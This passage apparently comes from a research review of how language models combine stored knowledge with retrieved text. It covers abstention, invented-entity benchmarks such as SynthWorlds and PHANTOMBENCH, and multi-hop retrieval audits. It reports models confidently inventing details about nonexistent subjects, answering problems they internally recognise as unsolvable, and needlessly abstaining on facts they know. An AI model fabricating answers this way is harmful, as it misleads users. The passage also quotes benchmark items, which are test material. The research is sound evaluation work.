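Supplied text can also stop a model from giving an answer it has stored. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first questioned each model and kept only the facts it gave correctly. They then asked about those facts again, with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. For a question about someone's occupation, the documents described other people's occupations. The questions were multiple-choice and included "unknown" as an option, and the prompt told the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge.

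On questions from PopQA, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time and Qwen 2-7B 81% of the time, although each had previously answered those questions correctly. The three other conventional models chose it between 48% and 55% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it only 6% of the time.

When Cheng and colleagues told the six models to write out what they knew before answering, the share of "unknown" answers fell below 5% for every model, which shows that the facts were still in the weights. The instruction works well here because the experimenter knows that the documents are useless and the stored fact is correct. Someone designing a working system doesn't know either of these things.

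Models also suppressed stored knowledge when the text was useful but incomplete. In an example from the same study, the model is given a text in which someone called Z-man was born on Earth, and must give the shape of the planet he was born on. To answer, it must add the stored fact that the Earth is spherical. On a set of questions about invented organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36% of the time with no text and 60% of the time when the text supplied the new fact it needed. For Llama 3.1-70B, the share rose from 24% to 63%.

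Cheng and colleagues read 200 of the cases in which Llama had answered correctly without the text but incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model used only the text and the answer options, sometimes writing that the information was insufficient. They suspect that later stages of training teach models to answer from either a document or memory, but seldom from both.

A document about a new entity often supplies only the new fact, so the model may need stored knowledge to answer a question about it. For example, if a page gives the location of Dunmore Tools only as Ghent and the user asks which country the company is in, the model has to recall that Ghent is in Belgium.

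The control conditions in *In RAG We Trust?* show the most extreme case of a model abstaining when it could often answer from stored knowledge. With no passages, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs. With three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147. The test was small, covering one model and 37 distinct questions. Only the second condition instructed the model to answer from the passages alone, so the result is stronger evidence that the model followed this instruction than that irrelevant text distracted it.

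Losses are smaller with ordinary retrieval. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models 1,500 questions, with and without Wikipedia passages found by standard retrievers. For every model, the answer with passages was at least as good as the one without in more than 80% of cases, and for GPT-4o and o3-mini in more than 90%.

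These percentages make the loss of correct answers look smaller than it is, because a question that a model gets wrong both with and without retrieval counts as a success. If a model answers half the questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval makes 10% of all answers worse, the model loses a fifth of its correct answers. Larger models often scored lower on this measure than smaller ones because they had more correct answers to lose.

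### Questions about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is designed to test models on subjects they have no stored knowledge of. Jung and Gonen invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The models received no documents, so any specific description they gave of a subject was made up.

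Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated invented scientific, medical or legal terms as real 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but explained them 42% of the time when asked what they meant. Six widely used open models showed the same pattern on the full set, at 16% and 33%. Most real users ask questions of the second kind, which presuppose that the term exists.

Some of the invented terms are made of familiar words, so a model can interpret them reasonably without having stored anything about them, and the test counts this as a failure. But this doesn't explain all the answers. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

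The results probably extend to real but obscure subjects. Across combinations of model, question type and test set, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare real names, and 0.31 with those on common real names. A small company like Dunmore Tools would fall into the rare group. Jung and Gonen add that commercial chat products with web search often do better on invented names, probably because the search finds no matches. A retriever that always returns its nearest passages doesn't indicate when nothing matches.

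More capable models are not reliably better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and additional training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

Later results suggest that reasoning itself is not the whole cause. Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, explained invented terms 55% of the time at the low setting and 41% at the medium one. Ming and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when asked to explain their answers step by step. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems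 but often do not abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, part of the failure comes from how training rewards answers, and better detection of missing information would not fix it alone.

### Why the results differ

Several of these studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so their conditions can be compared with the model held nearly constant. In a further experiment, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the passages that answered a question with five highly ranked passages that did not. The output format required the model to mark each reply as "answer" or "abstain".

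Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a visa applicant asks whether a health surcharge is compulsory, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers the family. The pilot had 30 cases, each run five times.

| Study | Facts asked about | Supplied text | Instruction | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
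|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Known to the model | Irrelevant documents | Combine the documents with your own knowledge | Chose "unknown" 50% of the time |
| Cheng and colleagues | Known to the model | Irrelevant documents | First write out your own knowledge | Chose "unknown" 5% of the time |
| *In RAG We Trust?* | Mostly known | Off-topic passages | Answer only from the passages | Abstained 100% of the time |
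| Setiawan | Mostly not recalled without documents | Related passages without the answer | Answer only from the passages | Abstained 96% to 97% of the time |
| Mohammadi | Not checked | Material covering part of the question | None about how to use the material | Made a claim about 90% of the uncovered parts |
| Mohammadi | Not checked | Material covering part of the question | Answer only from the material and say what it does not cover | Made a claim about 6% of the uncovered parts |

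The instruction explains much of the variation. In Mohammadi's pilot, a single added sentence caused the drop from 90% to 6% and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 71% to zero. When a stricter model graded the answers, Claude's rates were 85% and 2%. Some of these claims were inferences from the material rather than stored knowledge. In one version, the visa applicant had to pay the surcharge and family members had the same entitlement, but the text left out what the payment covered. A reader could easily conclude from this that healthcare is free for everyone.

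The instruction also had drawbacks. Llama did not answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Some answers also overstated the material. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with an unqualified "no".

The answer format probably matters too. Cheng and colleagues offered "unknown" as an option, and Setiawan required models to either answer or abstain. Mohammadi's models wrote freely in the role of an advisory assistant and were not prompted to abstain. This may be why the same model chose "unknown" half the time when Cheng and colleagues invited it to use its own knowledge, but filled nearly every gap in Mohammadi's default condition.

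How relevant the text looks has a less consistent effect. The models in *FaithEval* often answered from passages that stayed close to the question. Setiawan's passages were also on topic, but two of the three models almost always abstained. The third, Phi-4-mini, answered 27% of the Natural Questions items until an explicit rule about abstaining reduced this to 1%. Models are much less likely to abstain when a passage seems to contain an answer. When Setiawan included a passage that supported a false answer, Llama answered 83% of the Natural Questions items instead of 3%. That evidence was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a check for missing information would not have stopped the model from answering.

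Whether abstaining helps depends on whether the fact is in the model's stored knowledge. A strict instruction to use only the retrieved text prevents an invented answer about an unfamiliar company, but also a correct answer about Colin Kaepernick's team. Permission to use stored knowledge allows both. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved text, most models abstained when a passage was incomplete, but often answered wrongly when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to cover it.

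When a fact has changed, a model allowed to fall back on stored knowledge can give an outdated answer. Joren and colleagues, like Park and Lee, would count that answer as wrong, in the same category as an invented name, so their error rates do not measure how often fallback fails because a fact has changed.

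## Experiments that repeat a task with invented names

A researcher can estimate how much stored knowledge contributes to a score by running the same task twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Suppose a model is given a set of documents and correctly answers where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, but fails when the same documents call him Derek Veylan. The model has stored facts about Reynolds and none about Veylan, so the difference probably comes from stored knowledge.

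Changing a single fact is a less reliable way to make familiar material new, because other facts may depend on it. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (*PhantomWiki*, 2025) give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require a correction to Beethoven's article, since the two may have met in 1787. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, 2026) criticize an earlier test that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, which leaves no sensible answer to a question about the European football championship. Renaming everything at once avoids these contradictions because the relations among the facts stay the same.

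### How SynthWorlds builds two matching worlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two collections of 6,290 pages that describe the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names. They took the facts from Wikidata. A program started with the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, repeatedly added connected entities, and then kept only a core in which every entity had at least 19 links to others. The two collections share about 161,000 facts.

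Gu and colleagues used a language model to generate a new name for each entity whose label begins with a capital letter. They gave the model the entity's type but not its real name, so cities received names that suit cities. Where one name derives from another, the new names keep the connection. Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. They moved every date forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. They left out other figures, such as populations and heights, because these can identify an entity even under a new name, as a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest.

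GPT-5-mini then wrote the pages, starting with the invented versions. If it had started with a page about a real country, such as Austria, it might have added facts it had stored about Vienna. It tagged each name with a database identifier and then rewrote the page with the real names. In one pair of pages, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, corresponds to Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. The sentences are otherwise nearly identical.

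To check that the invented pages were unrecognizable, Gu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that each page described a real entity under a false name and asked it to guess the entity. They removed every page it identified. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the text of 28 pages and found no contradictions. The whole set cost $372 in model fees, so other researchers can cheaply make new worlds once models have trained on the old ones.

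The two worlds don't match perfectly. One sample question in the real-name version asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which appears to be an invented name that the conversion missed. The date shift also gives Quor an award in 2043, an oddity that Silverberg's page doesn't have. Such flaws are unlikely to explain a 20-point difference between the worlds, but they could matter for a difference of two or three points.

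### One question in both versions

To make a question, a program selects two to four linked facts, each from a different page. GPT-5-mini writes a simple question about each fact and combines these questions into one, leaving out the names that connect them. The 1,200 pairs of questions have six structures, some of which follow a single chain of facts, while others need two chains that meet.

| | Real names | Invented names |
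|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born? | Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born? |
| First fact needed | Reynolds was born in Vancouver | Veylan was born in Metronis |
| Second fact needed | Vancouver is named after George Vancouver | Metronis is named after Altheon Metronis |
| What a model could answer without documents | George Vancouver, if it has stored both facts | Only a guess |

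The knowledge advantage gap, KA = *P*R − *P*S, is the score with real names (*P*R) minus the score with invented, or synthetic, names (*P*S). Answers to questions are scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In a closed-book test, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points. The near-zero score confirms that the models had no stored answers to the questions with invented names.

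### What retrieval does to the gap

Gu and colleagues repeated the questions with three kinds of supplied evidence. In single-step retrieval, or basic RAG, the system searches once based on the question. In retrieval interleaved with reasoning, the model writes one step of its reasoning, the system searches again, and the process repeats up to ten times. In the last condition, the model receives ten documents, including all the ones it needs.

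| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Single-step retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Retrieval interleaved with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

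Single-step retrieval raised every score, but it also widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. For two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the gap grew by 5.3 and 1.7 points. Each retrieval score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the smaller increases could be due to chance, although the gap widened for all four models.

Gu and colleagues take the widening as a sign that single-step retrieval reinforces reliance on stored knowledge. This could happen when a search only partly succeeds. If it returns the page about Reynolds but not the one about Vancouver, the model can supply the second fact from its weights, which it can't do for Veylan. An answer completed from the weights would be fallback in the strict sense, and it would usually be correct because the facts are old and well known. *SynthWorlds* does not measure how many answers arose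 this way.

Weaker retrieval of invented names also contributes to the gap. In GPT-5-mini's single-step condition, the top five results contained 56% of the needed pages in the real-name world and 45% in the invented one. Gu and colleagues consider retrieval quality a main cause of the gap. Their retriever, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index pages and process queries, so it may handle familiar names better. Some of the "knowledge advantage" could come from the retriever rather than the model that writes the answer.

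Interleaving retrieval with reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini, compared with the closed-book test. It helps because the model can search for names that aren't in the question. A search based on the question about Veylan can find Veylan's page, but the question doesn't mention Metronis. Once the model has read the page and written that Veylan was born in Metronis, the next search can find the page about the city. Gemini's score on invented names rose from 17.2 with one search to 38.3 with interleaving.

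A gap can shrink because a model performs worse. Interleaving also reduced the gap for gpt-oss-20b, from 20.8 points with one search to 12.3, but mainly because its score on real names fell from 41.0 to 30.7. Its score on invented names fell too, from 20.2 to 18.4. Gu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the model's difficulty in following the required format.

### When all the documents are present

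When given every document they needed, all four models scored higher on invented names than on real ones, by 2.0 points for GPT-5-mini, 4.9 for Gemini, 9.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 10.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored facts about real subjects distract models from the text. The scoring may also have contributed to the gap. A model that answers "USA" when the answer key has "United States" gets no credit for word overlap, whereas an invented country has only one name, which the model can copy from the document.

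Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *MemoReason*. They took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and generated ten versions of every excerpt with invented names, dates and numbers. Every prompt included the excerpt and an instruction to use nothing else. All nine models scored lower on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

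Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and both models did better with invented names in *SynthWorlds* and worse in *MemoReason*, so the conflict must come from the design of the tests. Tighidet and colleagues used a language model to accept answers with the same meaning, which removes any penalty for writing a real name differently. They also used ordinary Wikipedia prose and changed the numbers, while the *SynthWorlds* pages are model-written summaries of database facts. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. Together, they suggest that unfamiliar names have at most a modest effect on reading when the right text is present, and that most of the gap with retrieval comes from finding that text.

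Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models failed on the invented versions because they recited the real answer. Depending on the model, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the original fact. Because an invented name might not trigger the memory, they also tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only dates and numbers. The rate was still between 2% and 3.2%. This agrees with the conflict experiments in which models mostly followed a document that contradicted their stored knowledge. The tests do not show why familiar names make reasoning easier.

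A third of the *MemoReason* questions asked for something the excerpt did not state, so they directly test fallback. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models refuse less often when the names are real, but the results are mixed. On the reasoning questions of this kind, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly refused 4.2 percentage points more often with invented names than with real ones. The version trained to reason before answering correctly refused 5.5 points less often with invented names. For most models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

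### Page navigation

The other *SynthWorlds* task is closer to the work of a search agent. The agent starts on one page and must reach a named target page by following links, as in a game of getting from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. It has 30 steps, and at each one it can click a link or go back. The shortest route is usually about five clicks. The 1,000 pairs of tasks vary in difficulty. Random clicking would take an average of 50 to 1,000 steps to solve the easiest and up to ten million to solve the hardest.

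In one condition, the agent sees only the links on each page. In the other, it also sees the text of each page and of the target. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent reached the target.

| Model and condition | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, links and text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, links only | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
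| Gemini 2.0 Flash, links and text | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

Page text narrowed the gap for all six models tested, including by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini. It helped much more in the invented world. GPT-5-mini gained 10.8 points there and only 1.5 in the real-name world, presumably because it had already stored much of the information in the text.

The gap remained for every model because the text of a page describes that page, while stored knowledge can also suggest where its links lead. An agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area can guess that a link to Ghent will bring it closer, but an agent in the invented world has to open a linked page to find out whether it helps.

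Gu and colleagues looked for stored knowledge by counting the steps in which an agent's written reasoning mentioned an entity that had not appeared on any page it had visited. In the Brussels task, for example, an agent wrote that Ghent is in Belgium although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In the real-name world with links only, GPT-5-mini did this in 48% of steps and Gemini in 60%. With page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%. The rate was zero in the invented world, because a model can't recall facts about an entity it has never encountered.

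This is good evidence that agents fall back on stored knowledge about familiar subjects when they lack text. All of the observed fallback occurred in the real-name world, most of it when the experimenters withheld the page text. Gu and colleagues write that settings with new information offer only "limited scope for fallback". Citing these percentages as proof that models turn to memory when information is new would reverse the finding.

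The counts are also an imperfect measure of fallback. An agent that mentions Belgium might have clicked the same link anyway, and one that relies on a stored fact might not write it down. Some of the decline may come from the counting method. A page's text names many entities, so a remark about Belgium that counted as outside knowledge in the links-only condition no longer counts if the text has mentioned Belgium. Showing that a stored fact caused a click would require an intervention like the altered passages that Abbas and colleagues used.

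### What renaming leaves intact

Renaming hides facts about particular people, places and things, but not general knowledge. In the invented world, hospitals still have doctors, a parent's parent is a grandparent, and science fiction is a literary genre. The new names also contain clues. For example, a model can infer that the University of Metrovale is probably in Metrovale. Gu and colleagues found that agents had modest success on the easiest navigation tasks with invented names by using the meaning and arrangement of the links.

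Models therefore rely on stored knowledge whether the names are real or invented. General knowledge helps in both cases, so most of its effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The knowledge advantage gap measures only the benefit of facts about named entities, and a gap of zero would not mean that a model had worked from the documents alone.

Renaming does not test how models handle unfamiliar rules, such as the ceremonial presidency of Dunmore Tools. The relations in *SynthWorlds* come from the real world, so ordinary assumptions still hold. Testing what happens when those assumptions fail requires tasks with unusual rules.

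The design also doesn't test changed facts. Models have no outdated answers about invented entities, and the real-name pages largely agree with what models learned in training, so stored knowledge nearly always helps in the real-name world. Measuring the harm from outdated answers requires questions about recent real events.

A model might also recognize the real entity behind an invented name. The page for Mumbai became a page about Crescendo, a state capital and megacity that was briefly part of one foreign state and later part of another for almost 90 years. GPT-5-mini did not identify the city as Mumbai, but a stronger model might. A low closed-book score on invented names cannot rule this out, because the model would recognize the city only after reading its page.

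### Worlds with no real counterpart

Other researchers invent the facts as well as the names. *PhantomWiki* generates a population of fictional people with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and uses fixed templates to write a short article about each person. It then generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" and computes the correct answers from the invented facts. Because each test can use a new population, the answers cannot have been in a model's training text.

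Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. With 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit into a prompt, so the models had to search. With single-step retrieval, they scored about 10 or less out of 100. When they could search repeatedly while reasoning, GPT-4o scored 37, Llama-3.3-70B 31 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 23. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored only 5, which Gong and colleagues attribute to its poor use of the search tools.

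These results, like those of *SynthWorlds*, show that a single search is a poor way to answer multi-step questions about new entities. With one search, scores were close to zero on questions that needed five or more steps. As with Veylan's birthplace, the question doesn't contain the name needed for the next search.

*PhantomWiki* has no real-name version, so it can't show how much a lack of stored knowledge lowers the score. Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with new names or retrieval. In a world of 50 people, with every article and worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 51. A model may fail because it has no stored facts to help it, or because a chain of ten relatives is hard to follow. A paired design can separate these causes because the real-name and invented-name versions of a question need the same number of steps.

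*Parallel Universes* combines new events with familiar places and people. Zheng and colleagues created 41 networks of facts about fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, disasters and sports tournaments. In one example, a storm called Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. A model has stored a lot about Japan but nothing about the typhoon, and the invented facts are plausible enough not to contradict what it has stored. This combination resembles real news more closely than a world in which every name is new.

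The study's main aim was to compare ways of adding new facts to a model. With 542 facts to add, methods that look up facts in the network while answering were correct only 17% of the time and abstained 73% of the time. Zheng and colleagues write in one place that the models abstained even when the relevant facts were present, and in another that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts. If the facts were not retrieved, many of the abstentions were appropriate.

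Placing the facts directly in the prompt worked better, with an average accuracy between 54% and 63% for three small open models. Accuracy was 91% on questions about a single fact, but only 33% on questions about an event's likely consequences, which the supplied facts did not state. The models abstained on 44% of the questions about consequences, which required combining a new fact with general knowledge, such as how a major tournament affects a local economy. These abstentions resemble the behavior that Cheng and colleagues observed when a text supplied one of two facts a model needed. In both cases, the models would have done better if they had used more of their stored knowledge.

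Invented worlds give experimenters more control but are less realistic. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tests whether search agents believe a false article placed at the top of their results. It uses invented companies and court cases so that agents must reason from what they retrieve, and it describes this approach as a complement to tests on the real web.

### Whether training can change the gap

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, found that the knowledge advantage gap depends on how a model has learned to search, as well as on which facts it has stored. They trained small models as search agents by rewarding correct answers to questions about either real Wikipedia articles or *PhantomWiki* populations. They then tested the models on the two *SynthWorlds* question sets.

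Before either kind of training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 8 points higher with real names than with invented ones. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and fell to about zero after training in fictional worlds. The fictional training raised both scores, from 17.7 to 34.6 with real names and from 9.9 to 34.2 with invented ones. Kabra and colleagues argue that an agent trained on real articles can earn rewards by recalling facts, whereas one trained on fictional people has to find them.

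The effect varied among models. The scores that Kabra and colleagues report for the other three models imply that fictional training also closed the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, but only narrowed it from 4.8 to 3.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B. For Phi-4-mini, the gap widened from 7.0 to 8.4 points, although the model improved in both worlds.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models on fictional worlds also improves their answers to questions with real names when they don't have to search. Since the fictional facts don't help answer those questions, the paper concludes that models learn to combine facts and can apply this skill to facts they have never seen.

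## Step-by-step tests of multi-step questions

Some researchers split a multi-step question into its parts and check whether the model retrieved, recalled or correctly stated each fact. This can show at which step the model used stored knowledge, whereas comparing scores on real and invented names shows only how much stored knowledge contributes overall. Researchers using step-by-step tests have found many correct answers for which the retrieved text lacked at least one necessary fact.

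### How a model can skip a step

A model may associate the words of a question directly with its answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" In Wikipedia, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together more than 35,000 times. A model that has learned this association can answer correctly without identifying the CEO. Ju and colleagues found at least one such co-occurrence for over two-thirds of the 3,000 multi-step questions they checked.

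A single passage can also reveal the answer. One question in HotpotQA is which film stars Rose McGowan and features the daughter of a character called Earl McGraw. In an experiment in *From Crawled to Published*, a retriever found only one of the three pieces of evidence for this question, but the retrieved text contained the title *Planet Terror*. A model can pick that title because of McGowan's name, without learning who McGraw's daughter is.

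Stored knowledge can also fill in a step that retrieval missed, which is fallback in the strict sense. Another HotpotQA question asks which prize a British singer featured on "Hold On" won for their debut album. The retriever found none of the four pieces of evidence, and the name of the prize was not in the retrieved text, but the model still correctly answered "Mercury Prize".

### An audit of correct answers with incomplete retrieval

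Both HotpotQA examples come from an audit of 100 questions, 86 of which GPT-5-mini answered correctly. For 34 of the correct answers, the retriever had missed some of the evidence. The audit checked all 34 and found the answer's text in the retrieved passages for 26 of them but not for the other eight. *From Crawled to Published* attributes the 26 to single-passage shortcuts and the eight to memory.

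The evidence for this division is limited because it depends only on whether the answer's text was present. When asked for its best guess without documents, the same model answered 67 of the 100 questions correctly, so it may have recalled many of the 26 answers instead of reading them. In the other eight cases, the final fact probably came from memory, but the retrieved text may have helped with earlier steps.

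The prompt told the model not to use its own knowledge. With no retrieved text, the model followed this instruction and answered none of the questions correctly. With partial text, it gave at least eight answers that the text did not contain. This agrees with Joren and colleagues, who found that supplying documents makes models less likely to abstain.

Some correct answers required neither memory nor the right evidence. The paper also tested 50 questions that compare companies' financial figures, such as which of several named companies had the highest value. GPT-5-mini answered 17 of them correctly with incomplete retrieval, although it could answer only 6% without documents. The correct company appeared in the retrieved text in 12 of those 17 cases. In the other five, the model picked the right name from the list in the question.

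*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) tests for shortcuts more directly by removing the document needed for the first step and reporting separate results for questions whose first fact the model could not recall when asked. On two-step questions of this kind, removing the document lowered the accuracy of models with additional training from 63.9% to 36.2%. On four-step questions, accuracy did not fall (56.2% before, 57.2% after). A question with more steps is therefore not always a stricter test, since its later documents may be enough to identify the answer.

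### How much models can answer without documents

Many standard multi-step question sets are based on Wikipedia, a common source of training text. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested two models, without giving them any documents, on 3,869 questions from five sets. A DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B did so on 18.58%.

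The DeepSeek figure includes 818 PopQA questions that needed only one fact, so it is not purely a multi-step score. Cai and colleagues had also removed 256 questions that a search agent answered without searching. Even if the DeepSeek model answered all of those correctly, its score on the original 4,125 questions would be only about 41%. Exact matching also counts correct answers as wrong when their wording differs.

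When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked as a single search agent on the same questions, its exact-match score was 37.24%, almost the same as the closed-book result. The closed-book table lists the model only as "DeepSeek", so the versions may differ. A more lenient grader accepted 57.89% of the agent's answers. There is no closed-book score from that grader, so exact matching may hide some of the benefit of search. Still, a good score on these question sets is weak evidence that an agent found its answers by searching.

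Cai and colleagues see the high closed-book score as a sign that the training data overlaps with the test sets. However, the model could have learned the same facts from the Wikipedia articles without seeing the test questions.

A model may also know every fact a question requires and still fail to combine them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,508 questions for which Llama 3 8B answered every component question correctly. The model answered only 48% of the full questions correctly. A closed-book score on full questions can therefore understate how much stored knowledge a search agent could use, since an agent can recall the facts one at a time.

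### Checking the evidence at each step

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, checked the evidence retrieved for 2,417 two- to four-step questions from MuSiQue. GPT-4.1-mini split each question into smaller ones and retrieved three passages for each. A language model then judged whether the text retrieved so far contained the fact needed at each step. Its verdicts agreed with human labels in 92% of 200 cases.

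The necessary fact was present for 68.5% of first steps, 43.7% of second, 30.7% of third and 18.5% of fourth. As in *SynthWorlds*, later searches often need a name that an earlier search should have found.

Sometimes the retriever found the passage that annotators had linked to a step, but the passage did not state the needed fact. This happened at 27% of steps when Mo and colleagues counted all passages retrieved up to that point, and at about 9% under a narrower count for each step. Checking only whether the right document was retrieved would miss these cases.

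Mo and colleagues also trained a small model to flag steps that lacked their fact, and compared its flags with the final answers.

| Steps flagged as lacking their fact | Share of final answers correct | Number of questions | Correct answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 556 | 382 |
| One | 52.9% | 868 | 459 |
| Two | 44.9% | 690 | 310 |
| Three | 38.8% | 255 | 99 |
| Four | 8.5% | 47 | 4 |

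These figures imply that about 70% of correct answers were to questions with at least one flagged step. Some of the flags were mistaken, since the small model was wrong about a fifth of the time. Where the flags were right, the answers could have come from memory, single-passage shortcuts or guesses, and the counts do not separate these. The drop in accuracy partly reflects difficulty, because only the longest questions can have four flagged steps.

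### A three-step calculation

Stored knowledge can raise a model's score on multi-step questions. Suppose a question needs three facts, retrieval supplies each with probability 0.8, and the model correctly recalls a missing fact with probability 0.7. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, and all three succeed with probability 0.94³, or about 83%. If the model has stored none of the facts, the probability that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%.

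The table adds a case in which one of the three facts has changed, so the model's stored value for it is always wrong.

| What the model does when a fact is missing | Correct answers | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls it correctly 70% of the time and otherwise uses a wrong fact | 83% | 17% wrong |
| Does the same, but one stored fact is outdated | 71% | 29% wrong |
| Has stored nothing and abstains | 51% | 49% abstentions |
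| Has stored nothing and always guesses wrongly | 51% | 49% wrong |

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the model combines the facts correctly, and that one wrong fact always makes the final answer wrong. Real steps are not independent, because if the first search fails to find a name, the next is likely to fail too. Facts about an obscure subject may also be both hard to retrieve and absent from the model's weights, in which case 0.7 is too high for the facts that retrieval misses.

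Stored knowledge raises accuracy in this example, but it also makes errors harder to notice. A system that fills every gap from stored knowledge always gives a complete answer, so the user cannot tell which answers depend on a wrong fact. If the system abstained instead, the user would know that something was missing.

### How a wrong step affects the rest

An outdated fact early in a chain of steps changes what the system looks for next. For example, an agent might search for Marta Quist's university even though she has left Dunmore Tools. Search agents can also put a name from memory directly into a query.

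Cai and colleagues give an example of a planning mistake. The question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A small model asked who his mother was when it should have asked about his father. The search component correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The model then asked about her parents and ended with Helenor Hay instead of Margaret Montgomerie. Each search result was accurate, so checking the results against their sources would not have revealed the error.

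The final score counts that answer as wrong, but it doesn't reveal a wrong step that leads to a right answer. Suppose the question asks for the nationality of Dunmore Tools' chief executive, and both Quist and Denham are Belgian. A model that still identifies Quist as chief executive is scored as correct, but the same outdated fact would produce a wrong answer about the chief executive's age.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer multi-step questions using supplied facts and to write out an answer for each step. When the training rewarded only the final answer, 94.72% of final answers were correct but only 16.33% of intermediate ones were. Also rewarding the format, the number of steps and the intermediate answers raised intermediate accuracy to 87.30%, but final accuracy only to 95.64%.

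The 16.33% score counted only intermediate answers in a required format, and the model usually wrote a different number of steps from the reference, so its reasoning was not necessarily wrong in every other case. The score was already 14.13% before this stage of training, which rewarded only the final answer. That reward therefore failed to correct the steps but did not cause the problem.

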